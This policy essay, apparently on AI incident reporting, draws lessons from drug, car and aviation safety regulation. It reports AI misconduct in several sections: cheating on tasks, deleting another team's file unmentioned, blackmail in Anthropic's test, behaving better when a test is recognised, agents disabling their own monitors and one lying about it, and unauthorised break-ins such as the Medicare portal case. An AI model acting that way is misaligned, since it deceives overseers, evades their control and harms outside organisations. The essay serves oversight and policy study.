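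A developer can estimate how many failures the grader misses by testing it on known failures. In the invented report above, the grader caught 30 of 40 known failures, or 75%. If it catches the same share of new ones, the 45 confirmed failures imply about 60 real ones. The same correction applies when the grader detects no failures. If it misses a quarter of them, 1,000 runs with none detected are consistent with a true rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 failures in a million tasks.

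The known cases used to test a grader have to resemble the undetected ones. A developer that tests its grader only on crude cheating will overestimate how much subtle cheating the grader finds.

### When the test doesn't resemble use

Extrapolating to a million tasks also assumes that those tasks resemble the test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a task is impossible, as in AISI's misconfigured test, and does so in 10% of those cases. If its developer runs 1,000 tasks and 10 are impossible, the model has a 35% chance of completing the test without misbehaving. In ordinary use, perhaps one request in ten is impossible. The model would then misbehave about 10,000 times in a million tasks, over three times the limit inferred from the clean test.

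More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't solve this. Running one prompt a thousand times measures the model's behavior on that prompt very precisely but provides little evidence about its behavior on others. The invented report therefore gives the number of task variants as well as the number of runs. It also shows that two of the 50 variants produced 31 of the 45 failures, which is probably the most useful clue to the cause.

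### How drug regulators find patterns without denominators

Drug regulators compare the reports about one drug with the reports about all other drugs. If an unusually large share of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, the drug may be harming the liver, however many people take it. The usual measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario* gives the standard layout, in which *A* is the number of reports of the reaction for the drug of interest, *B* is the number of reports of anything else for that drug, and *C* and *D* are the same counts for all other drugs.

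PRR = [*A* / (*A* + *B*)] ÷ [*C* / (*C* + *D*)]

The same formula works for reports sorted by AI model. The table below uses the real totals from Reward Hacking in the Wild (3,607 incidents and 237 cases of unauthorized access), but the split between "Model A" and other models is invented.

| | Unauthorized access | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| All other models | 177 | 3,030 | 3,207 |

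Unauthorized access makes up 15% of the reports about Model A (60 of 400) and 5.5% of the reports about other models (177 of 3,207). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 15 divided by 5.5, or about 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.6. Researchers commonly look for a PRR above 2 and at least three cases, criteria that Model A would easily meet. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* applies this rule to liver drugs.

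The ratio depends on what else people report, so a PRR of 2.7 does not mean that Model A breaks into systems 2.7 times as often as its rivals. Suppose the developer fixes most of Model A's other faults, so that the other reports fall from 340 to 100 while the 60 break-in reports stay the same. The PRR rises to 6.8, although the model is safer than before. A model that misbehaves twice as often as its rivals in every category would have a PRR of 1.

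### Distortions in report data

*Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders*, a study of cancer drugs, lists several known biases in drug reports. Each would probably affect AI reports too.

- **Notoriety effect:** people report a reaction more often once it has attracted attention. Reports of AI break-ins probably rose after the Hugging Face incident, whether or not break-ins did.
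- **Ripple effect:** attention to one drug increases reports about similar drugs. News about one developer's agent may lead customers to look harder at its rivals.
- **Weber effect:** reports rise soon after a drug goes on sale and later decline. Developers may replace an AI model within months, so a new model still in its early peak could look worse than an older one.
- **Masking:** many reports about one drug can hide a problem with another.

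Masking could be a problem because a few popular models may generate most of the reports. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports compared in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, and using it alone as the comparison amplified the signals for the other drugs 4.8-fold. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. An AI database would be smaller, and its most dangerous events would be among the rarest. A regulator should therefore recalculate each ratio without the most popular model.

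Even specialists overinterpret these ratios, which normally can't establish what caused an event, how often it occurs or which product is safer. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 100 published studies that found many overstated causal links or wrongly compared the safety of drugs. The FDA considers its reports less useful for comparing drugs in the same class and for studying events that are common anyway. Competing chatbots are roughly like drugs in the same class, and false statements are common for language models.

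A regulator can use a high ratio to decide where to look next. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* describes a warning from 2023 about suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A later analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm the concern. AI tests have denominators, as trials do, and an AI regulator that saw a high ratio for unauthorized access could ask for a controlled test of Model A within days.

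### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Models are much easier to compare when they are all tested the same way. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

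| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A report should name the specific model, because one that said only "Claude" or "Gemini" would be close to useless. Models from the same developer can score very differently. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

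The uncertainty is large enough that chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Neon's 8.0% is just outside that range, but Neon's score is uncertain too, so the order of the two models could plausibly be reversed. Both are too far from Gemini 3.8 Flash for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different patterns. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The developer of the first model could look for what is special about that one scenario and perhaps fix the problem, while the second model could cheat in almost any task.

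The scores depend on what Gray Swan counts as cheating, which includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not mention this. A grader looking only for attempts to fool a test would probably not have counted this as cheating.

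A rate means little by itself. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's runs, the same rate that Gray Swan found for Claude Opus 5. But AISI was testing hacking, while Gray Swan gave its models everyday work, so the two models may have quite different propensities to cheat.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are realistic. A regulator could address both problems by requiring developers to submit full prompts confidentially and publishing only the scores. It should also ask who paid for a test. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private ones to AI developers.

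### Models that recognize a test

All these rates could be too low if models behave better when they think they are being tested. Two studies from 2025 found that models can do this. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

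This comparison doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the better behavior, because the model sorted the runs itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence from an experiment that varied how aware models were of being evaluated. Greater awareness reduced covert misbehavior.

More recently, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes several sources that found explicit "metagaming" in models' written reasoning. Metagaming roughly means reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task. It may raise the measured rate of cheating, since a model that thinks about how a test works may also find ways to cheat on it. Test recognition can therefore make a rate too high or too low, depending on the behavior.

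Developers can report some of this with little effort by searching the reasoning in each run for signs that the model suspected a test. Suppose a model shows such signs in 600 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 6 of those (1%), but misbehaves in 40 of the other 400 (10%). In ordinary use the model would seldom suspect a test, so its rate of misbehavior would probably be closer to 10% than to the overall 4.6%. Even 10% could be too low, because the model may have recognized some of the other 400 runs as tests without writing it down.

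More runs can't correct this bias. If a model recognizes every test run and always behaves well when it does, even three million runs without a failure would put no upper bound on its failure rate in use. The regulator would also need evidence from ordinary use, such as the number of confirmed failures per million monitored tasks.

### Comparisons a regulator can make

The safest comparison is between two versions of one model on the same test, with the same prompts, tools, safeguards and grader. If the old version fails in 20 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 40 of 1,000, the failure rate has probably risen (the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points). With only 100 runs of each version, a rise from 2 failures to 4 could easily be chance. The regulator should also check whether the new version recognizes the test more often, because a model that recognizes tests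 can seem to improve.

Readers can reasonably compare different companies' models when someone runs them all through the same test, as Gray Swan does, and the differences in results are much larger than the uncertainty. They can reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Grok 4.7 on those 25 scenarios, but they would need more evidence to conclude that it would cheat less in a hospital's computer system.

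Regulators can use companies' own reports to follow each company over time and to notice when several companies describe the same behavior. They should not rank companies by the failure rates in these reports, because those that test most thoroughly would look worst. Ranking by the number of reports would be even worse, because it would also penalize the companies with the most users.

A regulator could make companies' results easier to compare by asking every developer to run a small set of common scenarios alongside its own tests. If Developer X finds deception in 6% of its own runs and Developer Y in 1%, but both find 3% on the common scenarios, the gap between 6% and 1% probably comes from their tests. The regulator would have to keep the common scenarios secret and replace them regularly, or developers might train their models to pass.

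## Making companies test and report candidly

A duty to report bad test results gives a company a reason not to run the test, and a company that never ran it has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built an economic model of this concern in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. One of the duties they had in mind was the FDA's rule on reporting animal findings during drug trials.

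### A model of testing and silence

In the model, each company sells a different product and doesn't know how harmful that product is. It can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by company. Customers know how harmful such products are on average, but they can't tell whether a particular company has tested. They bear any harm themselves, because the basic model has no liability. A company can prove its result if it chooses to publish it. Under a mandatory disclosure rule, the government can at least sometimes discover whether a company has a result.

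When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Customers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but only somewhat, because it may never have tested. Testing therefore carries fairly little risk, since a good result raises sales and a company that withholds a bad one loses only what it spent on the test. When disclosure is mandatory, a bad result also reduces sales, so companies test less.

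Let π(*h*) be a company's profit when customers expect harm *h*, E(*h*) the average harm, and *z* the harm customers expect from a silent company under the voluntary rule. The value of a test to the company is:

- **Mandatory disclosure:** E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*))
- **Voluntary disclosure:** E[max(π(*h*) − π(*z*), 0)]

A test is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which 90% of customers value a product at 5 and 10% value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, production is free, and a test costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the rest. If three quarters of products have the higher harm, the average harm is 5.5.

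Under mandatory disclosure, a company that doesn't test can sell only to the customers who value the product at 7. It charges them 1.5 and earns 0.15 per potential customer. If it tests and gets the good result, it charges 1, sells to everyone and earns 1. If it gets the bad result, it earns 0.1. A company that tests earns 0.325 on average, 0.175 more than one that doesn't. Even the cheapest test costs more than that, so no company tests.

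Under voluntary disclosure, customers assume a harm of 5.71 when a company is silent, and a silent company earns 0.129. A company that tests earns 0.346 on average. Testing is therefore worth 0.218, and companies whose tests cost less than that run them.

The table compares this example with a second one in which 80% of products have the *lower* harm. Welfare is the value customers get minus the harm they suffer and the cost of testing.

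| | Most products more harmful | Most products less harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests under mandatory disclosure | Nobody | Companies with cheap tests |
| Who tests under voluntary disclosure | Companies with cheap tests | Companies with cheap tests |
| Welfare, mandatory | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Welfare, voluntary | 0.163 | 0.70 |

Either rule can therefore be better, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that predicts which. But the voluntary rule's only advantage is that more companies test, some learn that their product is safer than average, and customers buy more of it. Companies keep the bad results to themselves, so a regulator that wants to know about dangerous AI behavior would gain nothing from the extra testing.

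The model probably exaggerates the deterrent for AI. It assumes companies can't improve a product after testing it, but an AI developer can retrain a system or restrict its access. It also assumes mandatory disclosures go directly to customers, whereas the state AI laws keep incident reports confidential, so filing one doesn't directly reduce sales.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that the people at risk are customers, who can refuse to buy. Customers soon notice when a programming agent fakes its test results, so its developer has a commercial reason to look for that. They may never notice that the agent attacked someone else's server, so developers are likely to be most tempted to skip tests for behavior that hurts outsiders.

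Making companies liable for all the harm their products cause would help. Customers would expect compensation and would not care about test results, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure would have the same effect in the model. Liability for negligence alone doesn't achieve this, because careful companies don't pay. For a catastrophe, even full liability would be weaker than in the model, since no company can pay more than it has.

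### Required tests

Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control what companies test, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it can. They give two examples from US safety rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

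An AI rule would have the same problem. If it required testing for deception only in programming tasks, a developer could comply without finding out how the model behaves when it handles payments. The rule should therefore name behaviors as well as tests. A developer would run the regulator's common scenarios and also design its own tests for each named behavior, with a minimum number of runs. It would do this before release, before wide internal use and after any major update.

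The developer should also have to state which of the named behaviors it did not test for, and why. In the model, a company can hide a bad result only because nobody can tell whether it ran the test. If it had to report untested behaviors, hiding the result would require signing a false statement to a regulator, which is far riskier than saying nothing.

### Outside testers

If someone else tests a model, its developer can't avoid a finding by declining to test. In August 2026 AISI published a report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the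 model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on generally released models. That rate is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would encounter such behavior. But AISI made the behavior public, and Anthropic followed in October with its own investigation.

Extra sources of reports are valuable even when the main one is thorough. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of about 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

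Outside testers of AI usually depend on the developer for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. A company that expected an embarrassing result could have stayed out.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access" and likened them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research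 center with some of them.

The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law could fix this by giving approved testers a right of access and letting the regulator choose who tests which company. It could also require testers to report serious findings directly to the regulator, so the developer couldn't conceal them by staying silent.

### What a company should have known

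US consumer product law also discourages deliberate ignorance. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about dangerous defects within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company that isn't sure can investigate, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days. After that, the commission treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent investigation would have revealed, even if it didn't investigate.

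Suppose an AI developer's monitor flags six runs in which a model may have switched off logging, and nobody reads the flags. Under a rule like the commission's, the developer would have to report the runs once it had had a reasonable time to read the flags. The TREAD Act is less demanding because it requires carmakers to report only what they already know.

Almost any failure looks predictable afterwards, so a standard based on what a developer *should* have known is safest when tied to specific warnings, such as a monitor's flag, a complaint from a hosting company, or an outside tester's published finding about the same model. Without such a warning, the developer would be responsible only for the tests the rule required.

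### Honda's missing claims

Penalties for failing to report work only if the regulator discovers the failure. From 2003 to 2014, Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early warning reports to NHTSA. The company blamed data entry and computer coding errors, and an overly narrow reading of what counted as a written claim. It had learned of discrepancies in 2011 but took about three years to act on them.

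In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half for failing to report the death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty and similar claims. Each half was the most the law then allowed. The first half came to about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $70 million that December over its own early warning reports, and Congress raised the limit for a related series of violations to $105 million.

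These penalties were large for reporting violations, but they came after NHTSA had accepted incomplete data on trust for more than a decade. A smaller fine in 2005, after a routine comparison of Honda's reports with its claims files, would probably have done more good.

AI penalties are small by comparison. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, less than even the smallest developer it classes as "large" takes in each day. If reporting a finding would delay a release by two weeks, a company that cared only about money would risk the fine, especially if it thought the state was unlikely to find out. The power to restrict a model until its developer files a complete report would be a stronger incentive, as the suspension of Cruise's permits was.

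### Breach reports to attorneys general

Who receives a report also matters. After a data breach, companies in some states have to tell the state attorney general as well as the people affected. The legal scholar Aniket Kesari found that identity theft complaints were 10.1% lower where companies had to report to the attorney general. States that closed the loophole for encrypted data had a similar drop.

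A likely explanation is that a customer who receives a breach notice can do little except watch a bank account, while an attorney general can investigate the company and sue it. That prospect may persuade companies to protect data better. The evidence is limited because people don't complain about every theft, and states that tighten one rule may also be improving enforcement in other ways. It still supports sending AI findings to an office that can act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services is better equipped to respond to disasters than to investigate a developer.

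### Pilots and railroads

Protecting people from penalties can produce far more reports than threatening them with penalties. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976 and has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives the fine or license suspension for reporters who broke a rule unintentionally, filed within 10 days and had no recent violations. Neither the confidentiality nor the waiver covers crimes or accidents.

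The railroad program also sends its reports to NASA, so distrust of NASA can't explain why only 23 companies joined. A pilot can file a report without an airline's permission, but a train engineer can take part only if the railroad has signed an agreement with the regulator and the unions not to discipline people for what they report. The big freight railroads resisted that condition. They promised to join after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, but negotiations over discipline then stalled.

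Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because the FAA can take away the license they need to work. Engineers at AI companies have no such license and mainly fear their employer, and a government promise not to impose a fine wouldn't reduce that fear.

AI is more like the railroads than aviation in most relevant ways. The company owns the logs, its staff usually owe it confidentiality, and only management can share a full account of a test. A program that developers could decline would probably attract the most careful ones. Removing names would also give much less protection than it does in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone who follows AI could probably guess which of ten developers had trained the model described in a detailed report.

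Aviation's practice of taking voluntary reports from different groups of workers would still work for AI. The FAA runs at least eight such programs, as Wei and Heim point out, and an AI agency could similarly open a confidential channel to developers' staff, contractors, testers and business customers. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and a simple form for the public. Mandatory reports would remain the regulator's main source of information.

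### What a safe harbor should cover

A *safe harbor* gives those who report protection from some penalties or liability. Kolt and colleagues propose one for developers that share safety information. They also propose sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it. Without these safeguards, a company could claim protection by filing a misleading account.

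The legal protection for companies that report should also be narrow. If filing a report protected a developer from lawsuits over the harm itself, the developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous and avoid liability by filing one. This would also weaken the incentive that liability gives companies to learn about their products' risks. A better rule would protect companies from penalties for prompt notices that turn out to be mistaken and for minor reporting breaches that they correct on their own. It would also bar the use of the report itself as an admission of fault. Victims could still sue, using the underlying logs as evidence.

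Developers should get the protection only if they report promptly, as pilots must. A developer would qualify if it reported an unauthorized break-in within three days, but not if it waited until a journalist called.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who could contradict a company's report. Since 2015, US law has let NHTSA reward workers at carmakers, suppliers and dealers who reveal serious safety problems or reporting violations. If their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. The engineer's information had led to the settlements that required Hyundai and Kia to file monthly lists of their internal investigations.

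SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, but it offers no reward for tips. Even if it paid 30% of the fine, the maximum fine of $1 million would yield an award of $300,000, which may not tempt someone who could lose a career and valuable company shares. A state that wants tips from senior researchers would need larger penalties or a separate fund for rewards.

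SB 53 also protects only reports about violations of the act or dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, and the threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. An employee who thinks the company has misreported a cheating rate may not know whether the law applies. Protecting any good-faith report about a behavior named in the reporting rule would be simpler.

### Records that outlast the first search

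Investigators can check a company's account only if the records still exist. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

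Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for its own model, Claude, to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as bad or worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its mistake, but it had found the fourth incident through an outsider's request, seven months after the event. If it had deleted its test logs after 90 days, nobody would have found that incident.

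GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The list should include full transcripts, the exact model version, the settings of the test environment and the monitor's flags, because an investigator who has only the transcript may not be able to tell a misbehaving model from a misconfigured test. Storing everything forever would be expensive and might endanger users' privacy. A rule could require developers to keep data from their own tests for a fixed period and data from ordinary use for a shorter one. Once an incident is reported, the rule could immediately bar them from deleting anything connected to it, even if lawyers directed the inquiry.

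### Examples the public didn't see

A company's records are of little use to people who see only the parts it selects. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

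They thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would have formed too favorable a view without being able to tell.

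Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, the public learned of the weakness only with Anthropic's consent. The reviewers also saw only the internal report, not the data behind it.

METR had better terms for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic provided extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This is some evidence that METR is not too close to the company to criticize it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from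 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was also critical, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try to replicate it, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge how good the investigators were. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A regulator could allow redactions for confidentiality but see everything itself and require a public note wherever a company's redaction affected a conclusion.

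Serious incidents need investigators whom the company can't choose or dismiss. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is a precedent. It looks for causes instead of assigning blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. CSET proposes a similar independent agency for AI. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face break-in were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered.

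### GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum

The largest developers would leave much more to voluntary cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information with one another. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* conflicts with GovAI's recommendations on several points.

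| Issue | GovAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Mandatory reports | Voluntary sharing is generally better |
| Scope of reports | Include training, testing and internal use | Specific thresholds or categories of harm, drafted with developers' input |
| Investigation | Independent for serious incidents and near misses | Response led mainly by the developer, with outside help |
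| Lessons for other companies | Regulators ensure that developers share them | Developers share them under voluntary agreements |
| Protection | Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Clearer legal protection for sharing; sharing should not trigger a duty to report |

The clearest conflict is over near misses. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that broad mandatory reporting triggers would make important reports harder to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This is a fair objection to requiring companies to report every anomaly, but a much weaker one to requiring reports on a short list of serious events. The brief also predates the Hugging Face break-in, and the Forum doesn't speak for all its members on every point. OpenAI, for example, has since asked California to strengthen its law.

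The Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check. Its agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". None of these plainly includes a tendency to deceive monitors, although the examples of dangerous capabilities include model autonomy. Developers outside the Forum don't take part, the same weakness that left the railroad program with 23 members.

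The two sides are closer on deadlines than they look. The Forum objects to timelines that a company could meet only if it had already found the root cause. A company could send a short first notice before finding the cause and follow it with updates.

The Forum is also right that companies will share less if sharing creates a legal duty. Suppose one developer warns another, through the Forum, that its own model has learned to hide actions from a certain kind of monitor. The warning should not count as a report, and the second developer should not have to report having received it. But the first developer would still have to report its finding to the regulator if it is serious enough to be reportable. The second developer would have to report if it checks its own model and finds the same behavior. If it received a specific warning and chose not to check, the rule on what a company should have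 known would apply.

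## Three AI cases put through the older rules

In September and October 2026, OpenAI disclosed three episodes in which its models had behaved dangerously. It observed one in tests before release and another while agents were working inside the company. The third reached a government computer system in Australia. Enough dates are public to estimate what each older rule would have required, and when.

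All three cases come from OpenAI, partly because it has chosen to publish such cases. On September 16 it released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior. Other developers may have similar cases unknown to outsiders.

### The shelved model

On Monday, September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

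*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to overstep in pursuit of a task. This is purely a propensity finding, because it compares the model's tendencies with those of earlier models. OpenAI acted on it before any customer had the model.

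The test date and failure rates aren't public. A reporting deadline could run from the "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" that OpenAI describes for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A failed blocking evaluation presumably leaves a dated record, but the bad results may have come from later tests. It also isn't public whether OpenAI told any regulator before the news broke.

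Jackson thinks the decision was probably right but that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A reporting duty would leave the decision with OpenAI but give an official the evidence, including when a company decides to release the model anyway.

### The weakened monitors

On October 20, OpenAI reported that two agents doing coding work inside the company had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and that one had then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one episode occurred on October 3, and OpenAI discovered the other on October 6. The news accounts don't give the date when staff noticed the October 3 episode.

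The agents ran on two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and it was building tests to find out. That question was still open when the public learned of the behavior, 14 days after OpenAI discovered the October 6 case. It isn't public whether any agency learned of it sooner.

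### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance program Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of June 19, when it was still June 18 in California.

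Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare incident for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company searched "billions" of old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the incident by August 12. The day someone first recognized it isn't public.

OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. It wrote that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information, or deleted anything. Services Australia first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the security hole on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

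The notice came 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI discovered it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could provide a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of the response. It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

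### Applying each rule

Only SB 53 was written for AI, so the other rules apply here by analogy. Below, a model in testing or internal use counts as a drug in a trial, a model on sale counts as a drug or car on sale, and someone else's computer system counts as a public road. Deadlines for the Medicare case run from August 12, so they are the latest possible dates.

Canceling a release is clearly a safety-related change, so the drug-trial rule would have required OpenAI to report the GPT-6.1 Astra results. The 15 days run from the company's own determination, which OpenAI had evidently made by September 28, so the report would have been due by October 13. It would have described the tests, compared the new model's rates of deception and overstepping with its predecessor's, and stated that the release had been canceled.

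The same rule would cover the other two cases as serious and unexpected reactions during a trial, unless OpenAI had already listed the behavior among the known risks. The report on the monitors would have been due on October 21, one day after OpenAI published its account. The Medicare report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the email. But OpenAI could argue that it had *documented* the break-in by August 12 without yet *determining* that it was reportable, which would make the report due later.

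The 15-day rule for drugs on sale wouldn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which never went on sale. Whether it would apply to the monitors and the Medicare portal depends on the meaning of "serious". Nobody died, went to the hospital or needed treatment, so a literal copy of the drug definition would require no report in either case. If "serious" included behavior that could cause grave harm unless someone stopped it, both reports would be due, on the same dates as under the trial rule.

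The deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. If a developer's logs were treated like posts on a drug company's own website, the period would start on the day of the event, whether or not anyone had read the logs, and the Medicare report would have been due on July 3. That is almost six weeks before the date by which OpenAI is known to have documented the break-in.

Early warning reporting is harder to apply to AI models than to cars because a company can run a model internally while customers are also using it. NHTSA defines a field report as one about a product made for sale and "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", whether or not anyone has verified the report. GPT-6.1 Astra never left OpenAI's control. GPT-6 Astra had customers, but the copy that removed its monitor was running inside the company.

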